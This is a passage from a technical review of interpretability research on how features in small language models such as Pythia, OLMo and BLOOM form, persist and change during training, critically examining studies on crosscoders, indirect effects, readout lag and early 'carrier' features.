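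Testing all the features in a 16,384-feature dictionary by deleting them one at a time would take 16,384 deletions for every prompt. Attribution takes much less compute because one gradient calculation covers all the features. It multiplies each feature's strength by the slope of m with respect to that strength, which assumes that m changes linearly as the feature shrinks to zero.

Attribution's assumption of a constant slope often fails. Suppose a feature raises the correct verb's score by an amount equal to the feature's strength, up to a strength of 1, and has no further effect above that. If its current strength is 2, the slope there is 0, so attribution estimates an effect of 0, although deleting the feature would lower the score by 1. Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the slope at several points between zero and the actual strength. With ten points, from 0 to 1.8 in steps of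 0.2, the slope is 1 at the first five and 0 at the rest. The average slope is 0.5, so the estimate is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which matches the effect of deleting the feature.

Bayazit et al. and Ge et al. both use ten points. The result is still an estimate, and it can be wrong for a feature whose effect depends on the others, because the method shrinks all the features together.

### The relative indirect effect

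To compare a feature's importance across checkpoints, Bayazit and colleagues divide the size of its indirect effect at each checkpoint by the total over all of them:

RelIE at checkpoint c = |IE at c| / Σ |IE|

Suppose a feature for plural nouns has average effects of 0.22, 1.10 and 0.88 after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Dividing each by their total, 2.20, gives relative indirect effects of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40. The feature mattered little at the first checkpoint, became important by the second and stayed important to the end.

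These scores don't show how large a feature's effects are, so a feature whose effects were all a tenth as large would get the same scores. The formula also ignores the sign, so a feature that helps by 0.5 at the first checkpoint and hurts by 0.5 at the last scores 0.5 at both and looks persistent. Effects may also grow because a better-trained model makes more confident predictions. If every effect doubled between two checkpoints, every feature would score 0.67 at the later one, even though none had become more important relative to the others.

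The researchers tested this measure with the same deletions they used for the relative decoder norm, and it did better. Its average rank correlation was 0.945 for Pythia-1B and 0.952 for OLMo-1B, and it was 0.934 in the case where the norm did worst. The measure should do well on this test because it estimates the effects of the same deletions, but the result confirms that the gradients are accurate enough for the strongest features.

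### From word endings to parts of speech

Bayazit and colleagues applied the measure to subject-verb agreement in three models. The English prompts range from "The octopi", which needs "have" instead of "has", to "The granddaughters of every customer", where a singular noun separates the plural subject from its verb. To choose checkpoints, they plotted each model's accuracy on these prompts and the similarity of its middle-layer activations between checkpoints. They picked the checkpoints where either curve changed noticeably, plus the final one.

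| Model | Checkpoints, in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion | Rises from about 50% to over 90% by 4 billion, then stays level |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion | Mostly level after 33 billion |
| BLOOM-1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion | Jumps at 6 billion, level after 55 billion |

The researchers trained crosscoders on neighbouring pairs of checkpoints and on the last three together. They then labelled each checkpoint's ten most influential features by reading the text that activated them most.

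In Pythia-1B, many of the features that affected predictions after 1 billion training tokens responded to particular tokens. One fired on words ending in "-ans", such as "vans", another on words ending in "-ists", and two more on "man" and "woman". Features that affected predictions mainly at 4 billion tokens included detectors for regular plural nouns and for groups of people, such as "students" and "bloggers". At 286 billion tokens, new features responded to prepositions and to nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance". Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the model moves from detecting specific tokens to detecting grammatical patterns.

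Of the nine top features specific to the 286-billion-token checkpoint, three respond to names, two respond to newlines and one has no label. Prompts like "The octopi" contain no newlines, so the newline label can't describe what those two features do in this task. A feature's strongest activations in ordinary text may be a poor guide to what its weaker activations do elsewhere.

The trend is also weaker in OLMo-1B. A feature for nouns formed from verbs already affected predictions at 4 billion tokens but had no measurable effect later, and three of the seven features specific to the 3-trillion-token checkpoint detect newlines. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that OLMo may retain surface-level detectors more than Pythia does.

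The features that mattered for agreement in Pythia kept changing after accuracy levelled off. Among the top 100, the strongest mostly mattered at both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but many others mattered at only one of the two. Some of this turnover could come from the L1 crosscoder splitting or dropping features. For example, the regular-plural detectors at 4 billion tokens and a detector for plural nouns in technical text at 286 billion could be one feature that the crosscoder split, and researchers could check by comparing when they fire. However, the neurons in Wilam's code model also kept changing after the loss on the relevant tokens had levelled off, which is some independent evidence that the turnover is real.

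The crosscoder also fits the last Pythia checkpoint worst. Replacing the model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.03 nats at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The final model therefore uses a good deal of information that the dictionary doesn't capture, and some of its important features may be missing from the lists.

The researchers labelled the features themselves, without seeing the features' relative indirect effects. For languages that none of them spoke natively, they used translators and checked the labels with at least one native speaker. They acknowledge that labelling is subjective, that gradient attribution doesn't guarantee a causal relationship, and that the conclusions depend on which checkpoints they chose. Features from early checkpoints were also harder to interpret, which could make a later rise in meaningful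 features look larger than it was.

### Shared features across languages in BLOOM

BLOOM-1B was trained on text in many languages, so Bayazit and colleagues could test whether different languages come to share features. They ranked features by their effect on agreement separately in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Hindi. At each checkpoint, they counted how many of the top ten features each pair of languages shared.

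The overlap was moderate at 6 billion tokens. It dipped slightly at 55 billion for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, then rose well above that level by 341 billion, although accuracy was similar at the last two checkpoints. Inaba and colleagues also saw language-specific features increase and then give way to shared ones in their English-Japanese model, but the shift came at around 4 billion tokens.

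Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that the other four share more because they have a common script and fairly regular agreement, whereas a Hindi verb can agree with its subject or its object, depending on aspect. Hindi's top features included possessive markers and verb endings for habitual actions. The difference could also be due to the amount of text, since Hindi made up only about 2% of the training data and Arabic about 5%, compared with 15% for French.

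Bayazit and colleagues interpret the overall rise as language-specific features merging into shared ones. At 6 billion tokens, for example, a detector for main verbs fired only in English. A feature for the concept "boss", which fired in five languages, was about equally important at 6 billion and 55 billion tokens and slightly less important at the end.

Other labelled features fit this account less well. A detector for plural nouns in all six languages had most of its effect at 6 billion tokens and then faded. The paper's example of a complex shared feature from the final stage fires on phrases like "accustomed to". Its relative indirect effects were 0.32, 0.31 and 0.37, so it was nearly as important at the start as at the end.

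The features behind the late rise may have little to do with grammar. The English and French lists share at least seven features that are specific to the checkpoint at 341 billion tokens. Two detect punctuation and brackets, and the other five have no label. Bayazit and colleagues similarly say that most of Hindi's overlap with other languages comes from punctuation detectors.

The dip at 55 billion tokens could be noise, because with only ten features per language, a change of one or two is noticeable. The researchers trained every crosscoder with three dictionary seeds, so they could check whether the dip appears in all three.

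### Plural nouns before phrase endings

Ge and colleagues looked more closely at sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", where a phrase separates the subject from its verb. They used their largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M and 1,000 prompts. They paired each prompt x with a version x̃ in which they had swapped singular and plural, and scored each feature as

attribution = [f(x) − f(x̃)] × slope

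The slope here is that of the difference in score between the two verb forms. A feature that is equally active in both versions scores zero, so the method picks out features that depend on the subject's number.

The main features began to contribute in an understandable order. Two plural-noun features came first, one of which specialised in plural subjects. A feature for compound subjects and for phrases that follow a noun came next. Two features that fire at the end of such a phrase, on a word like "desk", came last, and the second fires more accurately. Both must respond differently after "teachers" and "teacher" to score at all, so they also carry the subject's number to the place where the model has to choose the verb.

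Each of the last three features was in turn the largest contributor. Ge and colleagues interpret this as the model replacing parts of its circuit with better ones. But the two phrase-ending features have nearly the same function, and this same crosscoder split the detection of repeated text into three features that replaced one another. The model may instead have gradually improved one feature while the crosscoder assigned it to different entries.

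To test whether the attributions had found the right features, Ge and colleagues ranked features by their average score over all 32 checkpoints. They deleted the top features in one experiment and everything except the top features in another. A few tens of the 98,304 features were enough to destroy the model's performance or to restore it. Random features had far less effect. Ranking by the average favours features that matter at many checkpoints, so an even smaller set might be enough at any single checkpoint.

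The method also worked on other forms of agreement and on copying repeated sequences, but it only partly worked on indirect object identification, where the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Deleting the top features badly damaged performance, but keeping only those features didn't restore it. Ge and colleagues suggest that the features distinguishing the two names are only part of what the task requires. The scoring formula makes this likely, because a feature that leads the model to predict a name, whichever name it is, could be equally active in both versions of the prompt. It would then score zero even though the model needs it.

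### How much of an activation the model needs

In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) asked how much of an activation a model needs at each checkpoint to keep its predictions the same. They studied seven models, including three Pythia sizes and OLMo-1B, at eight checkpoints and six layers each.

Instead of sparse dictionaries, they used four older ways of writing an activation as a sum of fixed directions, such as singular value decomposition. They gave each direction a weight zᵢ between 0 and 1, called a soft mask, and trained the weights to minimise

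preservation loss + λ Σ zᵢ

The second term pushes the weights towards zero, so the mask keeps only what the first term requires. The researchers then put the masked activation back into the model and measured its predictions on new text. They compared four preservation targets:

- **Reconstruction** keeps the activation itself.
- **Fixed head** keeps the predictions that a trained linear map and the model's own output layer make directly from this layer.
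- **Downstream** keeps the model's real predictions, after all the remaining layers.
- **Transfer** rebuilds the final checkpoint's activation from an earlier checkpoint's.

| Target | Total weight kept | Change in predictions | Accuracy lost, in points | Activation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 73.0% | 0.009 | 0.37 | 0.215 |
| Fixed head | 83.4% | 0.014 | 0.47 | 0.270 |
| Downstream | 6.6% | 0.020 | 0.80 | 0.959 |
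| Transfer | 28.6% | 0.093 | 2.68 | 1.006 |

These values are medians over the seven models. The change in predictions is the KL divergence from the original predictions, divided by the model's original loss. Replacing every activation with the average activation would give an activation error of 1. The downstream masks have an error only slightly below that, yet the model's predictions barely change.

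This is possible because the remaining layers are much more sensitive to some directions than to others. For a small error Δ in the activation, the change in predictions is approximately

KL ≈ ½ Δᵀ G Δ

where the matrix G measures that sensitivity. An error of 2 in a direction with a sensitivity of 0.01 changes the predictions by 0.02. An error of 0.2 in a direction with a sensitivity of 4 changes them by 0.08, even though its squared length is 100 times smaller.

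SAEs and crosscoders also learn by reducing reconstruction error, so they may contain many features that the model hardly uses. A feature's decoder norm could rise at one checkpoint and its effect on predictions much later, or never. But Bernas and colleagues didn't test sparse dictionaries, and their exact percentages depend on the one value of λ they used.

Bernas and colleagues report how well the masks preserve predictions as training goes on. In the Pythia models, masking changed the predictions more at later checkpoints, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 1.00 for the first three targets. In EuroBERT-210M, which learns by filling in hidden words, masking changed the predictions less at later checkpoints. Despite its title, the paper doesn't date when concepts become sufficient. Bernas and colleagues say that they set no threshold for sufficiency and don't follow individual concepts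 from one checkpoint to the next.

The Pythia trend could have a trivial cause. Early in training, a model predicts nearly the same tokens in every context, so almost any mask would preserve its predictions. Researchers could check this by setting all the weights to zero at each checkpoint and measuring how much the predictions change.

### Information that the output matrix does not yet express

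An internal feature can affect the model's predictions only through the readout, the model's output matrix. *Learning to Read Out* (October 2026) shows that this complicates any attempt to determine when a model learned something, because training is still changing the readout too.

A token's score, or logit, is ℓ = h · w, where h is the last hidden state and w is the token's row in the readout. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

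Δℓ = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

The first term comes from the hidden state, the second from the readout, and the third from both changing together. The same formula holds for the difference between two tokens' scores if w is the difference between their rows.

Suppose w is the readout's row for "are" minus its row for "is", and it starts as (1, 0). Plural subjects produce the hidden state (0, 1) and singular subjects produce (0, −1). The score difference between the two verbs is 0 in both cases, so the model can't choose the right one, although a probe could separate the cases perfectly. Later in training, plural subjects produce (0.5, 1.2) and w is (1, 0.6). The difference is now 1.22, of which 0.5 comes from the change in the hidden state, 0.6 from the change in the readout and 0.12 from the two changes combined. Someone who saw only the model's outputs couldn't tell these contributions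 apart.

To track the readout itself, the paper fits a crosscoder to the readout's weights. The crosscoder takes each token's row of weights at 32 checkpoints as input, where an ordinary crosscoder takes the token's activations, so it needs no text and covers the whole vocabulary. Each feature is a direction shared by a group of tokens. When the hidden state moves along that direction, the scores of all those tokens move together. Using this dictionary, the paper finds that Pythia's readout reorganises between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training.

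The paper then compares what the hidden states contain with what the model outputs. For prompts like "The keys to the cabinet", a probe on Pythia-1B's last hidden state identified the subject's number with 97% accuracy at step 512, but the model chose the right verb 50% of the time, which is chance. By step 2,000, both were at 100%.

The readout may not explain this particular gap. The researchers also passed the step 512 hidden states through readouts from other checkpoints, and the best of these did no better than chance. The hidden states therefore had to change as well before the model could express the number. Another possible cause is that the model matched the verb to the nearest noun. That noun is always singular in these prompts, so the model would always choose "is" and be right half the time.

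Passing hidden states from step 1,000 through the final readout raised Pythia-1B's accuracy from 80% to 92.5%, but this gain depended on the final readout's overall orientation. When the researchers rotated the final readout to match the step 1,000 readout as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%.

Better evidence that the readout lags comes from predicting ordinary text. On Wikipedia articles in nine languages, applying the step 1,000 readout to hidden states from step 256 lowered the loss by 1.50 nats, and applying it to those from step 512 lowered it by 0.15. However, only 2.3% of this text was English, while most of Pythia's training data is English. On the English text, the best readout lowered the loss by only 0.05 nats at step 256 and 0.06 at step 512.

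### Changing how fast the readout learns

To test cause and effect, *Learning to Read Out* trained 31-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens, changing only the readout's learning rate.

| Readout learning rate | Median step at which readout features peak | Step by which outputs caught up with probes |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of normal | 128 | 2,048 |
| Normal | 64 | 1,024 |
| Four times normal | 32 | 1,024 |

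In this experiment, the probes and the model's outputs were both used to predict which of four frequency classes the next token belonged to. The early gap between them was larger when the readout learned more slowly. With the slowest readout, hidden states from step 256 did better by 0.91 nats with the step 512 readout than with their own. With the fastest readout, each checkpoint's hidden states did best with their own readout.

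The learning rate affected early performance much more than the final result. After 0.27 billion tokens, the model with the fastest readout had a loss 1.20 nats lower than the normal model's, but by the end all the runs were within 0.06 nats of each other. Someone comparing two training methods early on could therefore prefer one only because its readout learns faster.

The experiment shows that changing the readout's learning rate can change when information appears in the outputs. It doesn't show how large the effect is in bigger models. The researchers trained each model once, and the readout made up about 42% of their models' parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B. Changing the readout's learning rate also changes the hidden states, because the gradients that train the earlier layers pass through the readout.

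### Dates taken from behaviour

A date based on a model's outputs marks when the model can express some information, which its hidden states may have contained earlier. For simple agreement in Pythia-1B, the gap between what the hidden states contained and what the model could express was still at its widest at step 512 and had closed by step 2,000, so from step 512 onwards the delay lasted at most about 1% of training. A delay of this length matters a lot for claims about what happens around step 1,000 but very little for features that appear at step 50,000.

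The relative indirect effect has the same limitation, because it measures a feature's influence on the model's own outputs. At step 512 (1 billion tokens), one of the Pythia checkpoints that Bayazit and colleagues chose, a feature could already represent plural subjects but have almost no effect on the verb. Its score could then rise at 4 billion tokens even if the feature itself hadn't changed. The score would correctly show when the model began to use the feature, but not whether the feature existed before.

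Reporting a probe's accuracy next to the model's own would help show when a feature begins to affect predictions, as long as researchers also run the probe at step 0, before any training. For a version of the indirect object task in Pythia-6.9B, a probe reached 93% at step 0, so most of its early lead over the model's outputs did not come from training. For choosing between "himself" and "herself", there was no such gap, and the probe and the model's outputs improved together.

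For some features, probe accuracy stays above the model's prediction accuracy through the end of training. In sentences like "The author that admires the senators", probes on the final Pythia-6.9B checkpoint identify the subject's number almost perfectly, up from 73% at step 0, but the model assigns the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one only 75% of the time. Researchers who required 80% accuracy from the model's outputs would conclude that it never learned to track the subject in these sentences.

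## Do a few early features carry the final model?

Stecher and colleagues argue that a few dozen features form in the first 1% of training, last to the end, and support much of what the finished model does. They call these features carriers. If they are right, researchers could find part of a model's core structure at step 1,000, when the model still predicts poorly.

Their evidence uses the lineages described earlier, which run through seven checkpoints. A carrier is a feature whose lineage covers at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 carriers in Pythia-160M, 37 of which (73%) were present by step 1,000, and 49 in Pythia-410M, 29 of which (59%) were present by then. At that step, Pythia-160M's validation loss was still above 5 nats, compared with about 2.9 at the end of training. About a third of the carriers present by step 1,000 were already weakly active at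 step 0.

Stecher and colleagues suggest that broadly active features survive because they receive gradients from many contexts, and that the other 99% of training mostly adjusts their directions. In an earlier paper, *Scaffolded representation learning in deep networks*, the same group followed features through 55 training runs of image classifiers and found a similar order. General features came first, then features for broad groups of classes, then features for single classes.

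### How the definition favours early features

A lineage is an unbroken chain, so a feature must appear by step 40,000 to cover four checkpoints. A feature that forms in the last 72% of training therefore cannot be a carrier, however important it is.

Stecher and colleagues report that stricter rules strengthen their result, because the share of early carriers rises. The counts behind those percentages show why:

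| Checkpoints required | Carriers in Pythia-160M | Present by step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51 | 37 (73%) |
| 5 | 43 | 37 (86%) |
| 6 | 37 | 37 (100%) |

Every row has 37 early carriers. A stricter rule removes only later carriers, and a feature that covers all six checkpoints must, by definition, be present at step 1,000.

The stated rule also seems incomplete. Pythia-160M had 3,198 active features at step 1,000, and 43% of the broadest quarter lasted to the end. Under the rule, all of these, about 340 features, should be carriers, but there are only 51. The researchers mention two more criteria in a note to one table. Carriers have to be roots, meaning their activations cover those of at least ten narrower features, and they need a "monotonically sharpening decoder". If this means that a carrier's direction must move steadily towards its final value, then the selection itself favours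 features whose directions settle slowly, and this slow settling is one of the paper's main findings.

Stecher and colleagues report that feature births per training step fell about 40-fold after step 1,000, but this figure also needs a correction, because the checkpoints are unevenly spaced. The first interval is 1,000 steps long and the second is 9,000, so the same number of births in each would give a rate nine times lower in the second. Births per interval, weighted by how many tokens activate each new feature, fell about eightfold in Pythia-160M and fivefold in Pythia-410M. Some of that drop probably comes from the poor agreement between dictionaries at step 0.

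### Are carriers just easy to match?

Each SAE in Pythia-160M activates 32 of its 49,152 features per token, so the average feature fires on 0.065% of tokens. The analysis keeps only features that fire on at least 0.5% of tokens, about eight times the average. Frequent features are the easiest to match, so some carriers could appear even in a model that never changed.

The small amount of training data adds to the problem. Each SAE was trained on 256,000 activations, so the average feature was active only about 170 times. The paper's section on layer 11 gives the total as 128,000, which would reduce that to about 85.

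As controls, Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis with three more seeds for Pythia-160M and two more for Pythia-410M, and trained another set of SAEs on more data. The number of carriers varied by at most 12% between seeds, and in every case at least 70% of carriers had been broad from the start. However, they don't say whether they varied the model seed or the dictionary seed, and similar counts don't mean that the same features recurred. None of these controls measures how many carriers the method would find if the model had stopped changing.

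### The cost of deleting carriers

To test whether the final model depends on the carriers, the researchers deleted all of them at once, across four layers, and measured how much the loss rose above a baseline in which SAE reconstructions already replaced the model's activations. For comparison, they deleted similar numbers of non-persistent roots, which are as broad as carriers but have shorter lineages, and of leaves, which cover no narrower features. They chose leaves that fire about as often as the carriers.

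| Deleted features | Pythia-160M, rise in nats (95% interval) | Pythia-410M, rise in nats (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

Deleting about 50 features out of thousands raises loss substantially. The result is much clearer in Pythia-410M, where deleting carriers raises loss more than twice as much as deleting either other group.

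In Pythia-160M, the intervals for the damage from deleting carriers and from deleting non-persistent roots overlap. The difference could still be real, because all the deletions were tested on the same 32 pieces of text, and a difficult piece could increase the damage measured for both groups. An interval for the difference would settle this, but the researchers don't give one. Their statement that deleting carriers does 91 times as much damage as deleting leaves has no clear meaning, because the damage from deleting leaves is indistinguishable from zero.

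The leaves were meant to be a near-zero baseline, but in Pythia-410M deleting them raised the loss more than deleting the non-persistent roots did. Firing frequency may explain this. The researchers matched the leaves to the carriers on how often they fire, but matched the roots only on layer and coverage. If the non-persistent roots fire less often, deleting them would affect fewer tokens. The fairer comparison would then be between carriers and leaves, where the gap is 0.28 nats.

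Reproducibility could explain part of the remaining gap. Features that fail to match from one checkpoint to the next are more likely to be unstable, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features matter less for predictions. Deleting non-persistent features could therefore harm predictions less, regardless of what happened to those features during training.

The researchers also deleted features one at a time and found that the damage per firing was about the same for roots, leaves and features in between. They conclude that the carriers' importance appears only when all of them are deleted together. To support this, they would need to compare the damage from deleting all the carriers at once with the sum of the damage from deleting each one separately. If the two were equal, the carriers would matter because they fire often, and would have no special joint role.

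The paper is also unclear about what "deleting" means. The methods section describes setting the features to zero, while the results describe replacing each with its average. Zeroing a feature that fires on many tokens also shifts the average activation, which can raise the loss even if the feature carries little information about any particular token.

### Nineteen features that are hard to interpret

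A language model labelled each carrier in Pythia-160M from the eight tokens that activated it most, and rated its confidence in the label. It rated its confidence as high or medium for 32 carriers, with labels such as "sentence-initial framing markers". The other 19 carriers responded mostly to fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, HTML separators, and the symbol that stands for an incomplete character.

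Deleting these 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats, as much as deleting all 51. The interval for the 19 is very wide, from 0.06 to 2.55, which suggests that a few of the 32 pieces of text produced most of the effect. Deleting the 32 interpretable carriers raised the loss by 0.001 nats, with an interval from −0.31 to 0.17. In Pythia-160M there is therefore no evidence that deleting the interpretable carriers raises the loss more than deleting leaves does.

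Stecher and colleagues reply that this doesn't make the result a mere quirk of the tokeniser, because all 51 features meet the criteria for carriers. Their reply gives a reason to think that a group of long-lived features exists, but not that the group as a whole supports the model's predictions.

The 19 features may still do something important. Each fires on at least 100 of the 20,000 sampled positions, but the labels are based on only the eight strongest activations. A feature that fires most strongly on broken characters could also fire weakly across ordinary text, and those weaker activations could account for its effect on the model. The division into 19 and 32 is also uncertain. When a second language model labelled 20 of the carriers, its concept matched the first model's for 18, but its confidence rating matched for only 10. The researchers report this breakdown only for Pythia-160M,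 so it doesn't weaken the result for Pythia-410M.

### Predicting carriers at step 1,000

The researchers next tested how well a feature's activations at step 1,000 predict whether it will become a carrier. They fitted a logistic regression to six properties of each feature, mainly how broadly it fires and how many other features it covers. Its AUC was 0.80 for Pythia-160M and 0.83 for Pythia-410M. An AUC of 0.80 means that a randomly chosen future carrier scores higher than a randomly chosen other feature 80% of the time.

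Finding the carriers is much harder than this suggests, because only 37 of the 3,198 features at step 1,000 were future carriers. The 37 highest-scoring features included four of them, which is 9.3 times better than chance but misses the other 33. The top 370 features, more than a tenth of the total, included only about 17, fewer than half of the carriers.

The predictor may also be accurate partly because some features are easier to match. It relies most on breadth, and broad features are less likely to fall below the 0.5% cut-off and more likely to recur in the next dictionary. Researchers could test this by training two SAEs on the step 1,000 checkpoint alone and checking whether the same six properties predict which features appear in both. If they do so equally well, the predictor's accuracy is not necessarily evidence about later training.

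One of the checks can't be right as described. The researchers trained the predictor on three layers of Pythia-160M, tested it on a fourth, and reported an AUC of 0.76 for layer 11. But an AUC can't be computed without at least one carrier in the test layer, and layer 11 has none.

### Activation patterns and directions

Each carrier's activations at step 1,000 already correlated strongly with its final activations, but its decoder direction at that step was nearly unrelated to its final direction. Stecher and colleagues conclude that a feature's function settles before its direction.

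The comparison doesn't show that activation patterns usually settle before directions, because it excludes the features that would contradict this. The researchers matched features by activation and rejected any pair with a correlation below 0.5, so no feature whose activations changed a lot could count as a carrier. They set no similar limit on direction. The finding does show that a feature can keep its activation pattern while its direction changes completely, which agrees with the sharp turn that Ge and colleagues saw around step 1,000.

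To measure how much the later change in direction matters, the researchers replaced each carrier's decoder direction in the final dictionary with its direction from step 1,000. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than deleting the carriers. They conclude that most of the carriers' importance comes from how their directions changed after step 1,000.

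A little geometry shows why an old direction can be worse than none. Suppose a feature has strength f, and its old and new unit-length directions have a cosine similarity of c. Deleting the feature causes a squared error of f². Using the old direction causes an error of

‖f d_new − f d_old‖² = 2f²(1 − c)

When c is near 0, this error is about 2f², twice the error from deletion. The old direction reconstructs the activation better than deletion does only if c is above 0.5.

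The experiment confirms that the step 1,000 directions no longer fit the final model, but a shared rotation of all the activations after that step could explain this. The researchers could test this by applying a Procrustes rotation to the directions before inserting them. The same control reversed the apparent benefit of a swapped readout in *Learning to Read Out*. Inserting random directions for comparison would show whether the step 1,000 directions retain any useful information.

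The researchers also replaced only the encoder vectors with those from step 1,000. This raised the loss by 0.58 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.44 in Pythia-410M, in both cases less than deletion did. The old encoders may still partly detect the right inputs, or their features may not activate, so that other features take their place among the 32 active ones.

### The collapse of layer 11

None of Pythia-160M's carriers are in layer 11, the last layer, because almost all of that layer's features disappeared between steps 80,000 and 120,000. Stecher and colleagues also measured the activations directly, without a dictionary:

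| Step | Active features | Average length of activation | Largest single entry | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 838 | 84 | 105 | 191 |
| 40,000 | 578 | 94 | 138 | 85 |
| 80,000 | 612 | 62 | 108 | 84 |
| 120,000 | 39 | 99 | 15 | 28 |
| 143,000 | 37 | 108 | 15 | 13 |

Effective rank estimates how many directions the activations spread across. If the variance were equal in 13 directions and zero in all others, the effective rank would be 13. The activations therefore grew longer while spreading across far fewer directions, and their largest entries shrank to a seventh of their size. The 37 remaining features fired on every token.

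This is strong evidence of a change in the model itself. An SAE trained on ten times as much data found 38 active features instead of 37, so undertraining doesn't explain the loss. The last layer studied in Pythia-410M kept about 580 active features and an effective rank of 181. Low rank alone doesn't explain the loss either, because layer 11, a middle layer of the same model, fell to an effective rank of 6 and its SAE still worked. Stecher and colleagues attribute the SAE's failure to a combination of low rank, the loss of the large entries, and a shift of the activations into the directions that the readout uses most.

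They also report that the model's validation loss kept falling throughout, so anyone watching only the loss would have missed the collapse. Other measurements cast doubt on whether the loss kept falling. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, found that the loss of Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters rose late in training. Pythia-160M's perplexity on WikiText was 30.5 at its best checkpoint and 33.4 at the final one. In models of this size and smaller, the last layer's activations also abruptly became more similar to one another around when performance fell. A large vector shared by all activations would produce that similarity, and could also explain why the same features fire on every token. Godey and colleagues are therefore probably describing the same event as Stecher and colleagues.

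The collapse also seems to recur across training runs. Van der Wal and colleagues grouped checkpoints into states using statistics of the model's weights, such as their size and variance. In Pythia-160M, the last change of state happened at about step 100,000, with little variation between seeds. They didn't examine layer 11's features, but that change falls in the middle of the collapse.

Small models don't have to collapse this way. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-million-parameter model with nearly the same design as the smallest Pythia. Its loss didn't rise late in training, and the effective rank of its readout didn't collapse. Another run, with less data and smaller batches, ended with a much lower rank but still no rise in loss. The researchers suspect that a difference in how the two designs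 arrange attention contributes to Pythia's problem.

The collapse affects two results about carriers. At layer 11 of the final checkpoint, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction damages predictions more than replacing them with their average. If the baseline for the deletion experiment includes this layer, as the description implies, the 0.90 nats in Pythia-160M were measured on a model that was already badly impaired. This could be one reason the intervals are so much wider than in Pythia-410M.

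The collapse also exaggerates how much carriers seem to organise the rest of the model. Stecher and colleagues link a broad feature to a narrower one in another layer if the broad one is active on enough of the narrow one's tokens. They report that the share of active features linked to a carrier, directly or through other features, grew from 31% at step 1,000 to 64% at the end. About half of that growth came between steps 80,000 and 120,000, when the number of linked features barely changed (from 1,396 to 1,415) but the total number of active features fell from 3,115 to 2,295, mainly because of losses in layer 11. In Pythia-410M, the share grew from 23% to 53% without such a collapse, but even there, overlapping activations don't show that the carriers helped the narrower features to form.

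### Features that form after the carriers

Other studies have found important features that form much later, including features for grammatical patterns and repeated text. These findings are consistent with early carriers, which make up about 2% of the active features in Pythia-160M at the end of training. Late features are also often so specific that they fire on fewer than one token in 200, so the carrier analysis would exclude many of them.

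They do conflict with the stronger claim that the first 1% of training largely fixes the model's structure and the rest adjusts its geometry. Even among the carriers in Pythia-410M, 20 of 49 appeared after step 1,000. Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, compared the outputs of Pythia's layers during training with their final state, using a similarity measure that rotation doesn't affect. A fifth of the way through training, the average similarity in Pythia-160M was only about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which a rotation of existing features can't explain.

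The timing also differs between models. *Learning to Read Out* found that nearly all features in Pythia-6.9B's readout persisted through training, while most in OLMo 2 7B's emerged late. These are features of weights rather than activations, but the difference is a reason not to assume that other models follow the same schedule as two small Pythia models.

In Pythia-410M, Stecher and colleagues compared early features with specialised features from the final checkpoint by measuring how much deleting each one changed the activations. The early features had more than six times the effect of the specialised ones at layers 4 and 17, and 1.2 times at layer 23. At layer 11, the specialised features had more than twice the effect of the early ones.

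Deleting the carriers can show that the final model depends on them, but not that the later features are unnecessary. Pythia-160M's loss fell by more than 2 nats after step 1,000, and new features could account for much of that drop. The researchers could estimate how much by keeping the carriers and deleting the features that appeared after step 1,000, then comparing the effect with that of deleting equally active features that were already present by then.

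## Do features that last through training also recur in runs from other random seeds?

A feature that lasts through one training run may not appear in another run with a different model seed. Lasting and recurring can have different causes, though both seem like signs of an important feature.

Each checkpoint inherits its weights from the one before, so a feature can last because nothing in training pushes the model to change it. Suppose a model has room for only one of ten equally useful features, and its random starting weights determine which one it learns. That feature could last to the end of the run, but another run would have only a one-in-ten chance of learning it. Runs with different model seeds inherit nothing from each other, so if a feature recurs across them more often than chance would predict, something they share must favour it, such as the training text, the tokeniser, the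 architecture or the training settings.

| | Recurs in other runs | Doesn't recur |
|---|---|---|
| **Lasts within a run** | The text or architecture favours the feature throughout training | The starting weights favoured it, and later checkpoints inherited it |
| **Doesn't last** | Every run passes through the same temporary stage | Many features would work equally well, and training drifts among them |

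Dictionary noise can also make any feature look as if it neither lasts nor recurs.

A feature can also last and recur without the model having learned it. Even random networks contain detectors for single tokens, and some of these may survive training in every run. Researchers therefore have to analyse features present at initialisation separately from those that emerge during training.

### Agreement between runs at step 1,000

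The PolyPythias runs, which van der Wal and colleagues released, are the natural place to compare lasting with recurring, because they provide ten runs of each model size with early checkpoints. The researchers compared the runs' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

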